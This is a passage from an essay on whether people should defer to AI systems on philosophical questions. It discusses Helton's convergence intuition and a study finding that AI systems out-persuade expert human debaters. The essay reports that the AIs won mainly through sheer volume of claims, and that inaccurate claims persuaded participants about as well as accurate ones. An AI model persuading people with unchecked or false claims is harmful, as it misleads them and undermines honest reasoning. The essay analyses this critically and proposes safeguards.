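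Kantians could likewise trust a machine to tell them what follows from Kantian premises, and utilitarians could do the same with theirs. Both groups would learn a great deal about their own theories, but their dispute would remain. Ross acknowledges a similar limit for human philosophers. Even if one group of researchers is on the right track, most of the groups that disagree with it must be wrong.

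Deference matters most if McGinn is right that humans cannot reach some answers by themselves. *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* (2025) argues that inquiring for oneself does not really conflict with deferring to authorities for knowledge one cannot acquire. The difficulty is knowing which authority to trust.

### Helton's two communities

Even if everybody accepted the machine's answer, philosophy might be worse off. In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2024) imagines two communities of philosophers, each with thousands of members at any time and centuries of books and conferences. In the convergent community, nearly everyone gives the same answers to the central questions. Most members might agree, for example, that free will is compatible with determinism, and argue only about why. In the divergent community, members defend almost every possible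 answer, and a new generation overturns any apparent agreement.

Helton finds it obvious that something is philosophically wrong with the convergent community, while the divergent one might be flourishing. She calls the first judgement the convergence intuition. The intuition leaves open what is wrong, which might be closed-mindedness or something else that goes with agreement.

Helton considers whether the intuition can be explained away. It may only reflect a preference for the kind of community people know, but many philosophers find their present disagreement embarrassing and would like it to end. It may come from imagining that dissent is punished, but Helton still has the intuition when she supposes that everyone thinks freely. If the members regard the remaining details as the central questions, she thinks they are neglecting deeper ones.

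Someone might still insist that the convergent community could be ideal and that we merely fail to imagine how. Helton replies that Leonardo da Vinci could sketch flying machines long before anyone could build one. We cannot picture, even roughly, how much better versions of our methods would bring philosophers to well-founded agreement. A plausible explanation, she argues, is that our methods are entirely the wrong ones. She therefore offers a choice:

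- **The anti-convergence thesis:** any large and long-lived philosophical community that agrees on the core questions is deficient in some way.
- **Philosophical primitivism:** present methods are so unsuited to philosophy that no amount of skill in using them could succeed.

Helton finds primitivism extremely unappealing and so tentatively accepts the anti-convergence thesis, though only for some areas of philosophy. She suggests that philosophy may have aims other than knowing the answers, such as knowing how different views support or undermine one another.

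### A community that has found the truth

Now suppose that the convergent community agrees because one of its members discovered a sound argument for compatibilism. Each new generation of students works through the argument, looks hard for a flaw and finds none. It is hard to say what this community lacks. Mathematicians have agreed for more than two thousand years that there are infinitely many primes, and nobody calls them dogmatic for it.

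Helton allows that a small or short-lived group could agree through compelling argument without any defect, but says the sense that something is wrong returns when she imagines thousands of people agreeing this way over many centuries. She also cites Kelly and McGrath's work showing that people who apply good methods perfectly may never agree. That is a reason to doubt that agreement will happen, but it does not show that agreement would be a defect if it did.

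Her intuition may instead be a sensible guess about what caused the agreement. Suppose 50 large communities settle into lasting agreement through upbringing, loyalty or social pressure, and one more does so because it has found the truth. If we know only that a community has agreed for centuries, the chance that it found the truth is 1/51, or about 2%, so we would be right to suspect it. We would be mistaken about the one exception, but a habit of suspicion that is usually right may persist even when we stipulate that we are considering that exception.

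The choice Helton offers also leaves out van Inwagen's explanation, that the methods are adequate but humans are not intelligent enough to succeed with them. Unlike primitivism, his view does not imply that even a far better reasoner would fail with our methods. It would also explain why we cannot imagine success. Leonardo had an advantage over us, because he had seen birds and knew that flight was possible. Even if primitivism is the only alternative, it could be true despite being unappealing.

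Her argument is more convincing against agreement that rests only on the machine's word. If thousands of philosophers accepted compatibilism only because the machine endorsed it, they would resemble a group organised around a doctrine, and none of them could tell whether the machine had made a mistake. Beebee (2025), in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, says that "philosophy", like "art", names both an activity and its product, and that each has its own value. This community would have the product but might lose the activity unless it continued to study the argument.

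### AI as a persuader

A machine could also persuade people without giving them understanding or a good reason to trust it. A person gains insight by seeing a reason that really supports a conclusion, whereas persuasion can work through good reasons, charm or a long list of doubtful facts. Someone whose mind has changed may not be able to tell whether good reasons changed it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, the AI and human persuaders tried to change the views or behaviour of 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They released the study in June 2026 and later revised it.

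In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the proposals and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

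| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters had spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that beat them. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

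The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

These claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

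When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The participants were discussing politics with strangers, and few probably held their views as firmly as philosophers hold theirs on free will. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Philosophers might therefore be harder to persuade, though nobody has tested this on a big philosophical question.

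### Why agreement after such a conversation is weak evidence

If an AI system persuades people that compatibilism is true, the strength of this evidence depends on how often it would have persuaded them if compatibilism were false. Suppose it converts 48% of opponents when its position is right and 40% when it is wrong. Each conversion then multiplies the odds in favour of the position by

0.48 / 0.40 = 1.2

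Someone who began at 50% should move only to about 55%. If the system were equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, the conversion would be no evidence. These rates are invented, because Hackenburg and colleagues studied policy proposals, which have no agreed right answers. But their results on inaccurate claims give little reason to think that present systems persuade much better when they are right.

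A million people agreeing with an answer would not make the case for it much stronger if the same system had persuaded them all. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a company had trained its model to defend compatibilism, widespread agreement with the model might mainly reflect the company's decision.

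Researchers could look for signs of insight by asking people who accepted an answer to explain the argument for it, respond to a strong objection and apply the answer to an unfamiliar case. People who accepted it only because they were overwhelmed by claims would probably do badly. But doing well would not show that the answer is true, because people can understand a bad argument.

### When accepting an answer would be reasonable

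One safeguard is a written argument with numbered steps, which people can check at their own speed. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a person has about 23 seconds to read and consider each one. Numbered steps would also let readers see exactly which premise they were accepting, so they could withdraw their agreement if that premise later turned out to be doubtful.

Checking an argument gets harder as it gets longer. A reader who judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of judging every step of a 1,000-step argument correctly (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Readers could divide the steps among themselves and check each one several times, but each reader would then depend on the others' testimony. Ross's defence of testimony would apply to this reliance if the readers had the same assumptions. A program could check whether the conclusion follows, so people could concentrate on the premises.

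A good record on questions with checkable answers would also help people accept a system's philosophical answers, just as a doctor's record helps patients trust advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. Suppose a system is right on 98% of checkable yes-or-no questions. Assume it is also right 98% of the time on philosophical questions if its skill carries over, and 50% of the time if it does not. The table shows how far we should trust its answer to such a question.

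| Chance that the skill carries over | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 10% | 55% |

Raising the score on checkable questions from 98% to 100% would add at most two points to any of these figures. Learning whether the skill carries over to philosophy would be more useful. Some parts of philosophy can be checked, such as whether an argument is valid or whether an objection misreads its target. A system that kept finding mistakes that philosophers had missed and then acknowledged, as a theorem prover did with Gödel's axioms, would build a track record in philosophy. People would then have a reason to believe it over a colleague, though its judgement of disputed premises would still be harder to test.

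Developers could also build systems to argue opposite sides. Each conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had only one persuader, so no opponent was there to challenge false claims. A second system could challenge them, but if it were less persuasive, the better debater might win with the worse case. Researchers could measure this by having the systems swap sides. Suppose that audiences move 10 points toward compatibilism when system A defends it and B attacks it, and 4 points away when they swap. If c is the effect of the case for compatibilism and s is the effect of A's greater skill, then

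c + s = 10

c − s = −4

so c is 3 and s is 7. Most of the movement in the first debate came from A's skill. The remaining 3 points show which case the audience found stronger, but a shared prejudice could produce the same result. As with written arguments, lasting changes of mind among informed opponents would be better evidence.

People need not be certain of an answer or understand it before they act on it. If a system with a good record concluded that fish feel pain, someone who thought the conclusion 74% likely to be right would have good reason to support more humane ways of killing fish. That person could keep studying the arguments and might eventually reject the conclusion.
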